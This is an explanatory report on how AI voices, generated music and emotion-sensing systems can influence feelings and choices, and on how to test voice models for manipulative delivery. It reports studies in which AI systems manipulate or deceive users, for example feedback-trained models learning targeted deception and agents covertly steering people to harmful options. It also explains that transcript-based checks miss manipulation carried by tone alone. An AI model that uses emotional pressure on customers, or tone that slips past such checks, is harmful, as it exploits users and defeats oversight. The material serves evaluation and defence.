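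AI callers seem to have more trouble when they ask people for money. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI was substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to repay overdue consumer loans. Handing the case to a human after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

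One possible reason is that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. If so, guilt may be one of the harder emotions for a synthetic voice to exploit, at least once the customer knows the voice is a machine's. This could be true even though people seem to have felt concern for an AI agent with a trembling voice, because concern is a different feeling from obligation.

### A month of daily conversations

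The experiments described so far lasted minutes, while people may use the same voice assistant for years. The longest controlled trial of ChatGPT's voices lasted 28 days and is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

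The participants used the three versions for different amounts of time:

| Version | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |

Much of the gap between text and voice may have nothing to do with emotion, because hearing an answer takes longer than reading it. Comparing the two voices is more informative. People spent 36 seconds a day longer with the engaging voice than with the other voice, which is an increase of 11% and adds up to about 17 minutes over the four weeks. That increase could matter to a company that makes money from attention.

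However, the researchers created the two voices with different system prompts, and the prompt for the engaging voice made the model more responsive and expressive in its words as well as its intonation. The extra 36 seconds could therefore come from better conversation. To find out, the researchers would have needed a version with the engaging words and the neutral delivery.

The researchers also measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, except at high levels of use. The abstract of the revised version reports no significant effects of the condition people were assigned to. The revision is the better guide, and it does not show that either voice made people reliably better or worse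 off than text.

The original analysis had a weakness that could create the appearance of such benefits. It compared people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot, but the version they were assigned had affected how long they spent. Six minutes a day was average for people who talked to the engaging voice, but those who typed to ChatGPT for that long were unusually keen. If keen users were lonelier to begin with in ways the questionnaires missed, text would look worse than voice even if the two had identical effects.

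In both versions, the people who chose to use the chatbot most had the worst outcomes. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the chatbot may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whom people prefer to confide in. Over the four weeks, preferences shifted from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. In separate experiments with five-minute text chats, even people who had wanted a human partner became more willing to choose AI after being assigned an AI partner. If these shifts last, repeated use could give an AI voice more influence over someone's feelings even if it sounds the same.

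### AI-generated soundtracks

There are far fewer experiments on AI-generated music, and most test whether people like it or can recognise it. In *PLOS ONE*, Nikolaj Fišer, Miguel Ángel Martín-Pascual and Celia Andreu-Sánchez (2025) measured the emotional responses of 88 people to videos with three kinds of soundtrack: music by human composers, AI music from detailed prompts and AI music from simpler ones.

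Viewers' pupils widened more with both kinds of AI music than with the human music. Viewers also rated the AI music as more arousing and the human music as more familiar. The three kinds of music did not differ reliably in how pleasant they made viewers feel. The detailed prompts also produced more blinking and a different skin response, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

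Mental effort also widens the pupils, so viewers may have been working harder to make sense of unfamiliar music. Still, the results give no reason to think that AI music has less emotional effect than human music when it accompanies a video. This fits the view that music works through mechanisms such as contagion and expectancy, which depend on the sound and the listener's past experience. The experiment did not test whether the music changed any decision, and Steffens's experiment with film scenes suggests that it often wouldn't.

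Daniel Shank and colleagues (2023) found that listeners liked music less when they thought an AI had composed it. The music may still have made them just as sad or tense, since people can dislike a tune and still be affected by its mood.

### What experiments with text suggest about sound

The strongest results on AI persuasion come from text, most strikingly from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 conversations. The AI moved people's views on policy about five points further than these experts did and raised more money for charity.

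These models had no voice, so an AI system doesn't need sound to be persuasive. Two years of progress probably explain the difference from OpenAI's 2024 test better than the medium does. Voice products that rely partly on a text model, such as GPT-Live, can use some of the same persuasive ability.

Speech may even be a disadvantage if people are persuaded mainly by facts, because it conveys facts more slowly than text does. The conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment averaged about 126 words a minute, roughly half the speed at which adults read. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared political videos with written versions of the same messages. People found the videos more believable, but the videos changed their attitudes only slightly more than the text did.

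Facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models used text conversations to try to get British adults to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

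In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the models to concentrate on information about the issue. These models raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other instructions, but they increased signing by about the same amount (12 points, compared with 13). The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the one based on information about the issue was the least effective at getting people to sign (16.2 points). People who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to act.

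The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not tend to produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is possible.

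If information doesn't drive actions, emotion might, and voices and music convey emotion well. The second experiment gives this idea only limited support. Emotional activation, one of its eight strategies, raised signing by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points, but all the other strategies raised it too. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies added 23.7. An emotional voice might increase the effect of emotional words, or the words alone might already produce most of the effect that emotion can have.

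These results are a reason to be careful with the voice experiments that measure only opinions, including OpenAI's and Busby's. A sad or confident tone could affect whether people sign, donate or cancel without changing their views, or the reverse. For the cancellation notice, the number of customers who stay is better evidence than their stated opinions of the membership.

Tadepalli argues that these effects mostly don't occur outside experiments, because political campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use highly persuasive models, yet there is no evidence of the effects that the studies would predict. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a reason. All of their strategies worked about equally well, so the hard part may be getting people to talk to the AI for several minutes, which their participants were paid to do.

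That obstacle is much lower for a company's own phone line. Someone who calls to cancel a subscription has to stay on the line until the voice system handles the request, and the company can use that time to try to change the caller's mind.

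## Systems that sense emotion and adapt their sound

A voice system can measure how a caller reacts during a call and change its sound accordingly. Engineers call this a closed loop because the listener's response to one sound helps determine the next. A film score, by contrast, stays the same however the audience reacts.

The idea comes from affective computing, which *Shifting Relational Paradigms for Affective Computing* (Gorman and Yao, 2026) describes as building systems that recognise, model and respond to human emotion. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named the field in a 1995 report and a 1997 book. In 1998, Picard, Jennifer Healey and Frank Dabek described a wearable "affective DJ" that used skin conductance to help choose the next piece of music.

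### How the loop works

A closed-loop system repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the listener's state from a voice, a face, a pulse or behaviour, such as how quickly someone answers.
2. It takes a target, which could be a feeling such as calm or an outcome such as a sale.
3. It sets the prosody or music that should bring the listener closer to the target.
4. It measures again and corrects its next choice.

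In *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety*, Xu and Li (2025) built a simple system of this kind. Forty anxious university students listened to generated music for 20 minutes while a wristband recorded their heartbeat and skin conductance. Every 30 seconds, software compared these readings with the student's baseline. If skin conductance had risen by more than about 0.1 microsiemens, for example, the software slowed the music by 5%, thinned out the melody and turned down the higher instruments. Five such corrections would slow a piece from 80 beats a minute to about 62.

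Other systems aim for a particular point on the scales of valence and arousal. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, estimate the listener's position from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. If e is the current position and e* the desired one, the next target is

e + α(e* − e),

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose that a listener's arousal is 0.6, the desired level is −0.4 and α is 0.5. The next target is then 0.1, halfway there. A language model turns the target into a plan for tempo, loudness and instruments, and a music generator plays it.

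*A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a loop that uses only two electrodes on the forehead.

### One loop with two objectives

The loop can be written as a small optimisation problem. Given an estimate ŝ of the listener's state, the system picks the sound x with the highest expected reward R:

x* = argmaxₓ E[R | ŝ, x].

If the listener has asked for calm, the reward can be the negative squared distance between how they feel after the sound (valence v, arousal a) and the calm they chose (v*, a*):

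R = −[(v − v*)² + (a − a*)²].

If the company wants a sale, R is 1 when the listener buys and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability that the listener buys.

Suppose that a tense, unhappy man opens a meditation app late at night. On scales from −1 to 1, his valence is −0.4 and his arousal 0.6. He has chosen a calm state with a valence of 0.3 and an arousal of −0.5. The app also sells a premium plan. All the numbers here are invented:

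| Sound | Predicted valence, arousal | Squared distance from calm | Predicted chance of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, soft voice over quiet strings | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 2% |
| Level voice without music | −0.4, 0.5 | 1.49 | 3% |
| Urgent voice over a quickening pulse | −0.5, 0.8 | 2.33 | 5% |

A system that optimises for calm picks the soft voice, while one that optimises for a purchase picks the urgent voice, which leaves the man further from calm than he started (1.70). The two systems use the same sensor, predictions and search, and differ only in which column they optimise.

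Both systems then measure again. If the soft voice brings his arousal down only to 0.3, the first system can lower its estimate of that voice's effect on him and try something slower. The second can record whether he bought the plan and use the result to correct its predictions.

The sales system doesn't need to represent his feelings. Deleting the columns about emotion would not change its choice. If relaxed people happened to buy more, both systems would choose the soft voice, so nobody could tell a system's objective from the voice alone.

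### Voices that adapt

In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a conversational system meant to help people with everyday emotions. The user describes an event, and a language model estimates how they feel and chooses a way to help, such as reconsidering what happened or taking a break. The system then talks it through with them. A text-to-speech model receives directions for pace, energy, pitch and pauses that suit the intended feeling, and the screen's colour and an animated face change to match. Afterwards, the language model estimates the user's state again from the transcript.

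The researchers recruited 24 American adults, 19 of whom completed the 14-day study. In 1,093 sessions, participants rated their feelings on nine-point scales before and after the conversation, without seeing the system's estimates. Its first estimates agreed fairly well with their ratings of valence (r = 0.68) but poorly with those of arousal (r = 0.24). When the researchers classified arousal only as high or low, the system was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% expected by chance.

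This is probably because the software worked only from text. Even when participants spoke, it transcribed their words before estimating anything, so it couldn't use their tone of voice. After conversations, it also tended to rate people as about 1.1 points calmer than they were.

On average, valence rose by 0.5 points during a session. It rose by 1.3 points when people started low (4 or below) and fell by 0.1 when they started high (7 or above). Moods tend to drift back from extremes anyway, and the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much the system helped. The researchers also did not compare speech with text-only delivery, so the results do not show whether the voice itself had an effect.

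How well participants felt understood had little to do with the accuracy of the estimates. This could help a manipulator, because a system can seem perceptive while misreading the user. Participants also grew used to the system. Over the two weeks, they wrote less but rated it slightly more helpful, and one said she missed talking to it on day 15. Quan and colleagues advise against using guilt to keep such users engaged.

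*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech-to-speech model of the same name that adapts its voice more directly. With each question, the model receives one number for the user's valence and one for their arousal. The paper calls this the target emotion, meaning the emotion the model should respond to rather than one it should cause. An anxious user is supposed to get a soft, steady voice and an excited user a lively one.

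To teach the model to use the numbers, the researchers wrote 500 neutral questions and generated 12 spoken answers to each, one for every emotion on their list. The question gave no clue to the user's feelings, so the model had to rely on the numbers. The researchers then measured how the replies changed with them. The table gives rank correlations:

| Feature of the reply | With user's valence | With user's arousal | With arousal, before this training |
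|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Variation in pitch | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Average loudness | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Speaking rate | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Brightness of sound | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

When the numbers indicate a more activated user, the model speaks in a higher, faster and more varied voice. The correlations are only moderate, perhaps because it was also trained to answer angry and anxious people calmly.

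Twenty people rated how well each model's replies suited the stated emotion. Sympatheia averaged 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the next best model and 2.23 for the model it was built from. The raters judged words and voice together, and nobody measured whether the replies changed how users felt.

The two numbers can come from the user or from a sensor. If a sensor gives probability pₖ to emotion k, which has position μₖ on the two scales, the system uses the average Σ pₖμₖ. This average can fall near emotions the user isn't feeling. For example, Sympatheia places sadness at (−0.75, −0.65) and anger at (−0.85, 0.85). If the sensor gives each a probability of 0.5, the average is (−0.80, 0.10), which lies between frustration and disgust.

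The researchers released the model publicly and said it isn't meant for manipulation. But a company could get an upbeat voice by entering "excited" for every customer, whatever the customer felt.

### Music that adapts

In *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025) used one system both to increase and to reduce people's pleasure, which came close to testing the two-objective example.

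Each participant first listened to three songs that gave them chills and three chosen by someone else, while earphones recorded their EEG. From this, software learned which musical features went with pleasure for that person and which EEG patterns went with their own songs. It then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. The pleasant playlists used songs from the top of the ranking and the unpleasant ones used the bottom. For one playlist of each kind, the software updated the ranking from the listener's EEG as the music played.

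| Playlist | Average chills | Pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, updated from EEG | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Pleasant, not updated | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Unpleasant, not updated | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Unpleasant, updated from EEG | 4.9 | 49.2 |

With playlist updating, the 20 participants had about twice as many chills when the system was set to increase pleasure as when it was set to decrease it. It is less clear whether the EEG helped, because the pleasant playlists with and without updating differed by 9.4 points in pleasure, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−3.6 to 22.5). Keio University's press release, *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026), nevertheless presents the updated pleasant playlist as better than all the others. The software may also have learned to detect familiarity, since it was trained on songs that participants already loved and songs that someone else had picked.

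*Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of personalised or generated music, ten of which used a closed loop. Four tested whether responding to the listener in real time helped, and all four found that it did. In one, Kana Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) ran the same music generator with and without EEG-based estimates of the listener's emotion. The version with the estimates brought the 20 listeners closer to the target emotions.

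However, that experiment also used EEG to judge the result, so sensor errors could have affected both the music and the measured result. The MindMelody trial has the same problem. MindMelody raised valence by 0.22 by its own EEG estimate, compared with 0.18 for a playlist that a person had chosen. Jin rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome. The median study had 22 participants, and none of the studies measured whether people expected the technology to work.

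Generated music can reliably express a chosen emotion. In *AffectMachine-Pop* (2025), the system's settings explained 93% of the variation in listeners' average valence ratings and 86% in their average arousal ratings. But listeners rated the emotion they perceived in the music, not the emotion they felt, which the researchers left for later work.

### How training could select manipulative sound

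In the meditation example, somebody set the system up to increase purchases. But a system whose training rewards sales or the time people spend with a product can learn to use an urgent voice without anyone choosing it, as the subscription model learned to sigh.

Expert iteration is a training method in which a model makes many attempts, is trained to imitate the successful ones, and repeats the process. In the invented subscription example, a sigh retains 10% more callers than a level voice. If the model imitates the successful calls exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a sigh by 1.1. A model that starts by sighing in 10% of calls would sigh in more than half of them after 24 rounds.

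Researchers have observed similar effects in text. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training models on feedback from simulated users led to harmful behaviour targeted at particular users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

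Real products use emotional tactics too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines manipulative messages that companion apps send when users try to leave, such as hints that the user is about to miss something. These messages are also text, and designers may have deliberately built in the tactics.

The idea that training would select manipulative delivery in the same way is therefore inferred from results with text rather than observed in audio. It is plausible because a speech-to-speech model predicts words and prosody together, and a reward for a successful call strengthens both. An instruction to be truthful might help even less than it does with text, since a sigh can manipulate without stating anything false. However, tone may affect sales so little that training rarely picks up the difference.

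Sensing emotion could make manipulation worse. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that real-time data lets a system target people in moments of weakness. A model could learn to do this without a label for weakness if callers with shaky voices bought more often after an urgent reply.

### Whether the sensors are good enough

One objection to these worries is that machines can't recognise emotion reliably. Much of the older evidence overstates their accuracy. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) points out that the usual tests of emotion recognition in conversation mostly use acted or partly controlled speech. A 2025 contest used podcast recordings instead, and *Lessons Learnt* (2025) reports that the organisers' baseline system chose the correct emotion from eight options 47.5% of the time.

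A system can have high accuracy and still fail on rare emotions, so researchers also use the F1 score. For sadness, this combines the share of "sad" labels that are correct with the share of sad clips that the system finds. Averaging the scores for all eight emotions gives macro-F1, which is 1 for a perfect system. The baseline scored 0.33, and the entry described in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (Ferreira, Gris and colleagues, 2025) scored about 0.40.

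*Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), a study by a Hong Kong team, reports a small test in which two open-source systems identified emotions correctly 61.5% of the time. But 58.5% of the speech was neutral, so a system that always labeled speech neutral would have done almost as well.

Annotators who label the emotion in recorded speech don't always agree, and *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) names this disagreement as one of the main difficulties. Annotators also judge how speakers sound, which may not be how they feel.

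Systems do better when they rate speech on scales than when they name an emotion. The contest's baseline scored 0.65 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement with the annotators. A voice evidently carries information about arousal that PAIR lost by using only transcripts.

Gorman and Yao make the more basic criticism that affective computing treats emotion as something inside one person, when part of it arises between people. In recordings of four-person meetings, they found that changes in one speaker's expressiveness helped predict changes in another's within a second, mainly when both were talking. If the same happens with machines, a voice assistant that measures a caller's tension is partly measuring a reaction to its own voice.

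Poor emotion recognition is a serious problem for a product that tries to comfort people. Eight of PAIR's 19 users said that it misjudged how strong their feelings were. But poor recognition gives customers much less protection from manipulation, because a seller only needs to be right slightly more often than chance. In another invented example, half of customers respond better to a gentle voice and half to a stern one, and the right voice sells to 12% while the wrong one sells to 8%. Choosing at random sells to 10%. A sensor that is right only 60% of the time raises this to 10.4%, or 400 more sales in every 100,000 calls. A large company could easily detect and keep such a gain.

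Songs that give one person chills can leave another unmoved, so Kondoh and colleagues built a separate model for each participant. In a Japanese study that Jin reviews, a system that chose nostalgic songs improved well-being more in older adults than in younger ones. Because of such differences, a single manipulative sound is unlikely to work on everyone, which gives companies a reason to collect more data about each customer.

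### Stress relief and accessibility

Some people benefit from adaptive sound and would lose that benefit under a ban. In Xu and Li's study, average anxiety fell from 18.2 to 11.5 on a standard clinical scale, and skin conductance also fell. Xu and Li warn that the effect is probably inflated, since there was no control group and 20 minutes of sitting quietly may have helped. Jin describes a 12-week trial with 500 students in which personalised music reduced stress 25% more than a non-personalised programme. The two programmes differed in several ways, so the music may not explain all of the gain.

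Other results are less encouraging. *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* describes a fifty-person trial of AlphaBeats, which trains people to produce more alpha waves, a brain rhythm associated with relaxation. Participants who had 15 sessions produced more alpha waves but didn't report feeling less stressed or more relaxed. There is good reason to think calming music helps some people, but much less evidence that sensing their emotions makes it help more.

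Sympatheia could help people whose voices don't convey how they feel. Parkinson's disease can flatten a person's voice, so an assistant that judges feelings by tone may treat someone in distress as indifferent. With Sympatheia, that person could enter how they feel. When the researchers used neutral-sounding questions, an AI judge rated how well the model's replies suited the stated emotion at 4.37 out of 5 if the model received the two numbers representing that emotion, and 1.88 if it didn't. Dindar and colleagues suggest assistive interfaces as one use, but they didn't test the model with disabled users.

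## Testing models for manipulative sound

A company that releases a voice model should test its efficacy and its propensity. Efficacy is whether the model's delivery can change what people feel and choose. Propensity is how often the model uses such delivery, either unprompted or when a developer gives it a goal such as retaining subscribers. A model that sighs whenever a customer cancels, but retains no extra customers by doing so, has high propensity and no efficacy.

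In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both in text conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of participants read cards with one-sided information. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal, and the rest talked to a model with the same goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

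In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. But the two versions were often about equally effective, and people changed their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it mostly on people who were already resisting. Still, counting how often a voice model sighs would be a poor way to estimate how many customers stay because of it.

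### A same-words trial

To measure efficacy, researchers can randomly assign people to hear the cancellation notice in a level voice or a disappointed one. If Y = 1 means that a person keeps the membership and w stands for the words, the effect of delivery is

Δ = P(Y = 1 | w, disappointed) − P(Y = 1 | w, level).

A third group could hear an equally expressive but cheerful reading. If more customers stay after hearing either expressive reading than after hearing the level one, liveliness may matter more than a disappointed tone.

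Keeping the words constant is hard with a speech-to-speech model because it generates words and prosody together. Researchers could record a disappointed-sounding reply from the model, then have a text-to-speech system read the transcript in the same voice but in an even tone. For a longer conversation, they could record a small set of replies in both versions and play whichever reply fits what the participant says.

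The trial needs four measurements:

| Measurement | When | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Felt affect, including guilt | Before the call and just after the notice | Whether the voice works through emotion |
| Choice, preferably with real money | At the end of the call | Whether the voice changes what people do |
| Awareness | After the choice | Whether people noticed the tone and saw its purpose |
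| Regret | After the researchers explain the trial | Whether people stand by the choice |

Asking participants about their feelings can change the result. In Schwarz and Clore's study, a question about the weather led respondents to discount their moods. Researchers should therefore ask only a random half of the participants how they feel before they choose. They also shouldn't infer choices from opinions, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

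Researchers can measure regret by explaining the trial and letting everyone reverse their choice. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people keep the membership after hearing the level voice and 530 of 1,000 after hearing the disappointed one. After the explanation, 50 people in the first group and 77 in the second cancel, so the disappointed voice's lead shrinks from 30 customers to 3. Both groups need the same explanation because some people would change their minds after any call.

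### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large trials. If p̄ is the average of the two groups' rates and δ the difference between them, each group needs about

n = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

people. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, z₂ is 0.842. To detect a rise from 50% to 53%, researchers therefore need

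n = 2 × 0.515 × 0.485 × 7.85 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

people per group, or about 8,720 in all. A rise from 50% to 60% would need only about 390 per group.

Testing whether the voice changes people's feelings is much cheaper than testing whether it keeps them subscribed, though detecting a small change in mood (0.2 standard deviations) would still take about 390 people per group. Researchers on a tight budget may be tempted to test only feelings, but a voice that makes people feel guilty may not keep them subscribed.

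Text-based persuasion trials have already reached the necessary scale. The attitude experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Testing each person several times reduces the number of people needed, but it is riskier with emotional voices because a mood from one call can last into the next.

Even a well-powered trial may not apply to other subjects or countries. Akbulut and colleagues found the model most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results from India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. A voice that fails to persuade British listeners to buy food supplements could therefore still persuade Indian listeners to invest.

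### Adapting a text trial

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-based trial that researchers could adapt for sound. In the trial, 233 people considered hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four on a ten-point scale, exchanged at least ten messages with an AI agent, and rated the options again.

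The agent was GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral agent was meant to help the user. The manipulative agent secretly promoted one of the harmful options, and a third agent did the same with a list of psychological tactics. This is how often participants switched to a harmful option:

| Type of decision | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
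| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one), but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched.

The researchers didn't ask whether the agent had an ulterior motive, so participants who suspected one raised it unprompted. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those who talked to the manipulative agent mentioned an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those whose agent had the list of tactics. A voice trial could begin with a similarly open question, since "Did the voice try to make you feel guilty?" would suggest the idea to participants.

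To study sound, researchers could keep the problems and ratings but use recorded speech. Half of the participants would hear a neutral script and half a manipulative one. Within each half, some would hear a level voice and others an emotional one. This would show whether an emotional voice makes manipulative words more effective, and whether it can influence people even when the words are neutral.

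But 233 people would be far too few for a test of tone. They were split between two types of decision and three agents, in groups of about 39, and each person made three decisions. Even if those decisions were independent, a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. That was enough to detect gaps of around 30 points, but tone alone is unlikely to have such a large effect.

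### Music and background sound

The same design works for music if everyone hears the same voice and only the background changes. Comparing the music with silence is useful but not enough, because any music may distract people or cover some of the words. Another group should also hear neutral music at the same loudness, and researchers can use a short quiz to check that everyone understood the offer. To find out why a piece works, they can remove one feature at a time, as with the burglar-alarm music.

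Each condition needs many pieces of music. Suppose that pieces meant to have the same effect actually vary, with a standard deviation of τ percentage points in how many customers they retain. If researchers compare k sad pieces with k neutral ones, the choice of pieces alone adds a standard error of

τ√(2/k).

If τ, the standard deviation between pieces of the same kind, is 3 points, a comparison of one sad piece with one neutral piece has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, even with a million listeners. With 20 pieces of each kind, that falls to about 0.9. Music generators make it practical to produce that many pieces. The same reasoning applies to testing several voices instead of one.

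A trial could also vary both the voice and the piano, so that some people hear both, some hear only one, and some hear neither. The 8,720 participants would be enough to estimate the average effect of each. Testing whether the piano's effect is three points larger with a disappointed voice than with a level one would take about 34,900 people.

If a system adapts its music to each listener, the comparison group can hear music that the system made for someone else. Both groups then hear the same kinds of sound, but only one group hears sound that responds to them.

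### Acoustic audits

Propensity tests need no human participants at first, because the subject is the model's behaviour. A tester can play the same recorded customer to a model many times and change only the system prompt:

| Instruction to the model | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Process the cancellation | How the model sounds without a sales goal |
| Process the cancellation, but try to keep the customer | Whether the goal alone changes its delivery |
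| Try to keep the customer without applying emotional pressure | Whether a prohibition works |
| Sound hurt that the customer is leaving | What the model can do when asked |

Software then measures each reply's average pitch, pitch range, loudness and speaking rate, along with spectral features such as how much of the voice's energy lies at high frequencies. The tester can check whether a sales goal moves these measurements towards the pattern for sad speech.

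The model may also use different words when given a sales goal, and words affect prosody. "Please stay" has a different melody from "Your membership ends on Friday." The simplest remedy is to require one fixed sentence in every reply and compare only that sentence. Otherwise, the tester can have a text-to-speech system read each transcript in a level voice and subtract the measurements of that reading from those of the original reply.

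Suppose the model speaks the fixed sentence 3 semitones lower when told to sound hurt than when given no goal, and 0.9 semitones lower when told only to keep the customer. The sales goal has then moved the voice's pitch 30% of the way to a deliberately hurt tone. The tester needs repeated recordings because a voice model's output varies. If the standard deviation of pitch between recordings is one semitone, about 175 recordings per instruction would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 semitones.

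A statistically reliable difference may still be too small to hear, or it may be harmless, since a company might want its voice to sound a little gentler when someone is leaving. Testers can use the audit to choose which recordings to play to people in a same-words trial.

### What transcripts and emotion classifiers miss

Testers often check a voice model by reading transcripts of its speech. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search written replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear. A voice can make both appeals through tone alone, so a transcript-only check will give the cancellation notice the same score whether it is read in a level voice or a disappointed one.

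A transcript can also differ from the words spoken. A developer's *Bug Report* on OpenAI's forum describes sessions in which gpt-realtime-2 spoke nonsense while the log showed an ordinary comparison of subscription plans. This happened only two or three times in two weeks, but it gives researchers a reason to keep the audio.

Emotion classifiers analyze sound, but developers train them on listeners' judgments, so they predict the emotion people hear in a sound, not the emotion it makes them feel. A classifier may correctly label a reply "sad" when one customer feels guilty, another feels irritated and a third feels nothing. Classifiers also seldom include a label for guilt. They can therefore help testers find models that sound sad at suspicious moments, but testers need to study listeners' reactions to learn how the sadness affects people.

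### Audio models as judges

A tester could instead ask a model that accepts audio whether a reply sounds manipulative. Such a model can explain its answer and consider the whole conversation, but it may make little use of the sound. According to *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), several studies have found that audio models rely on the words when the voice conflicts with them.

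In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested audio models with 189 sentences, each spoken in two different emotions. The models were given one version and had to pick which of two replies suited the speaker's tone. Guessing would give 50%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.2%. When it was given both versions and had to match each with its reply, it scored 84.3%. GPT-4o did poorly on both tasks (54.2% and 57.1%). Instructing Gemini 3 Pro to attend to the speaker's emotion raised its scores to 65.3% and 91.0%.

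The judges did worse in longer conversations, where they had to work out when and why the user had become frustrated. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.7% when it heard one version, while five human listeners each scored between 88% and 92%. Newer models may do better, and the judges were assessing a user's tone rather than an assistant's. Still, a tester would be wise to play a judge two readings of the same sentence, one with the sales goal and one without, and ask which puts more pressure on the customer.

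Paired comparisons have worked well elsewhere. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) had an automated judge compare pairs of spoken replies, and the resulting rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. The judge could still have disagreed with people about many individual pairs, because these figures compare only the overall rankings.

Judges given a single reply also tend to report a tone that fits the words, even when it is absent from the voice. *ParaS2S* (2025) reports this problem and reduces it by extracting the transcript and the vocal style separately before judging. Without this step, a judge might label a flat reading of "You can still change your mind" as pleading.

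People aren't a perfect standard either. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), human raters' scores for speaking style correlated with each other at only 0.253. The models' scores correlated with human ones at a little over 0.30, which is better but still weak. Averaging helps. If r is the correlation between two raters, the average of k raters has a reliability of

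kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where 1 means no random disagreement is left. With r at 0.253, it takes 12 raters to reach 0.8. A tester who asks two colleagues whether a voice sounds manipulative learns very little.

### Detecting manipulation in speech

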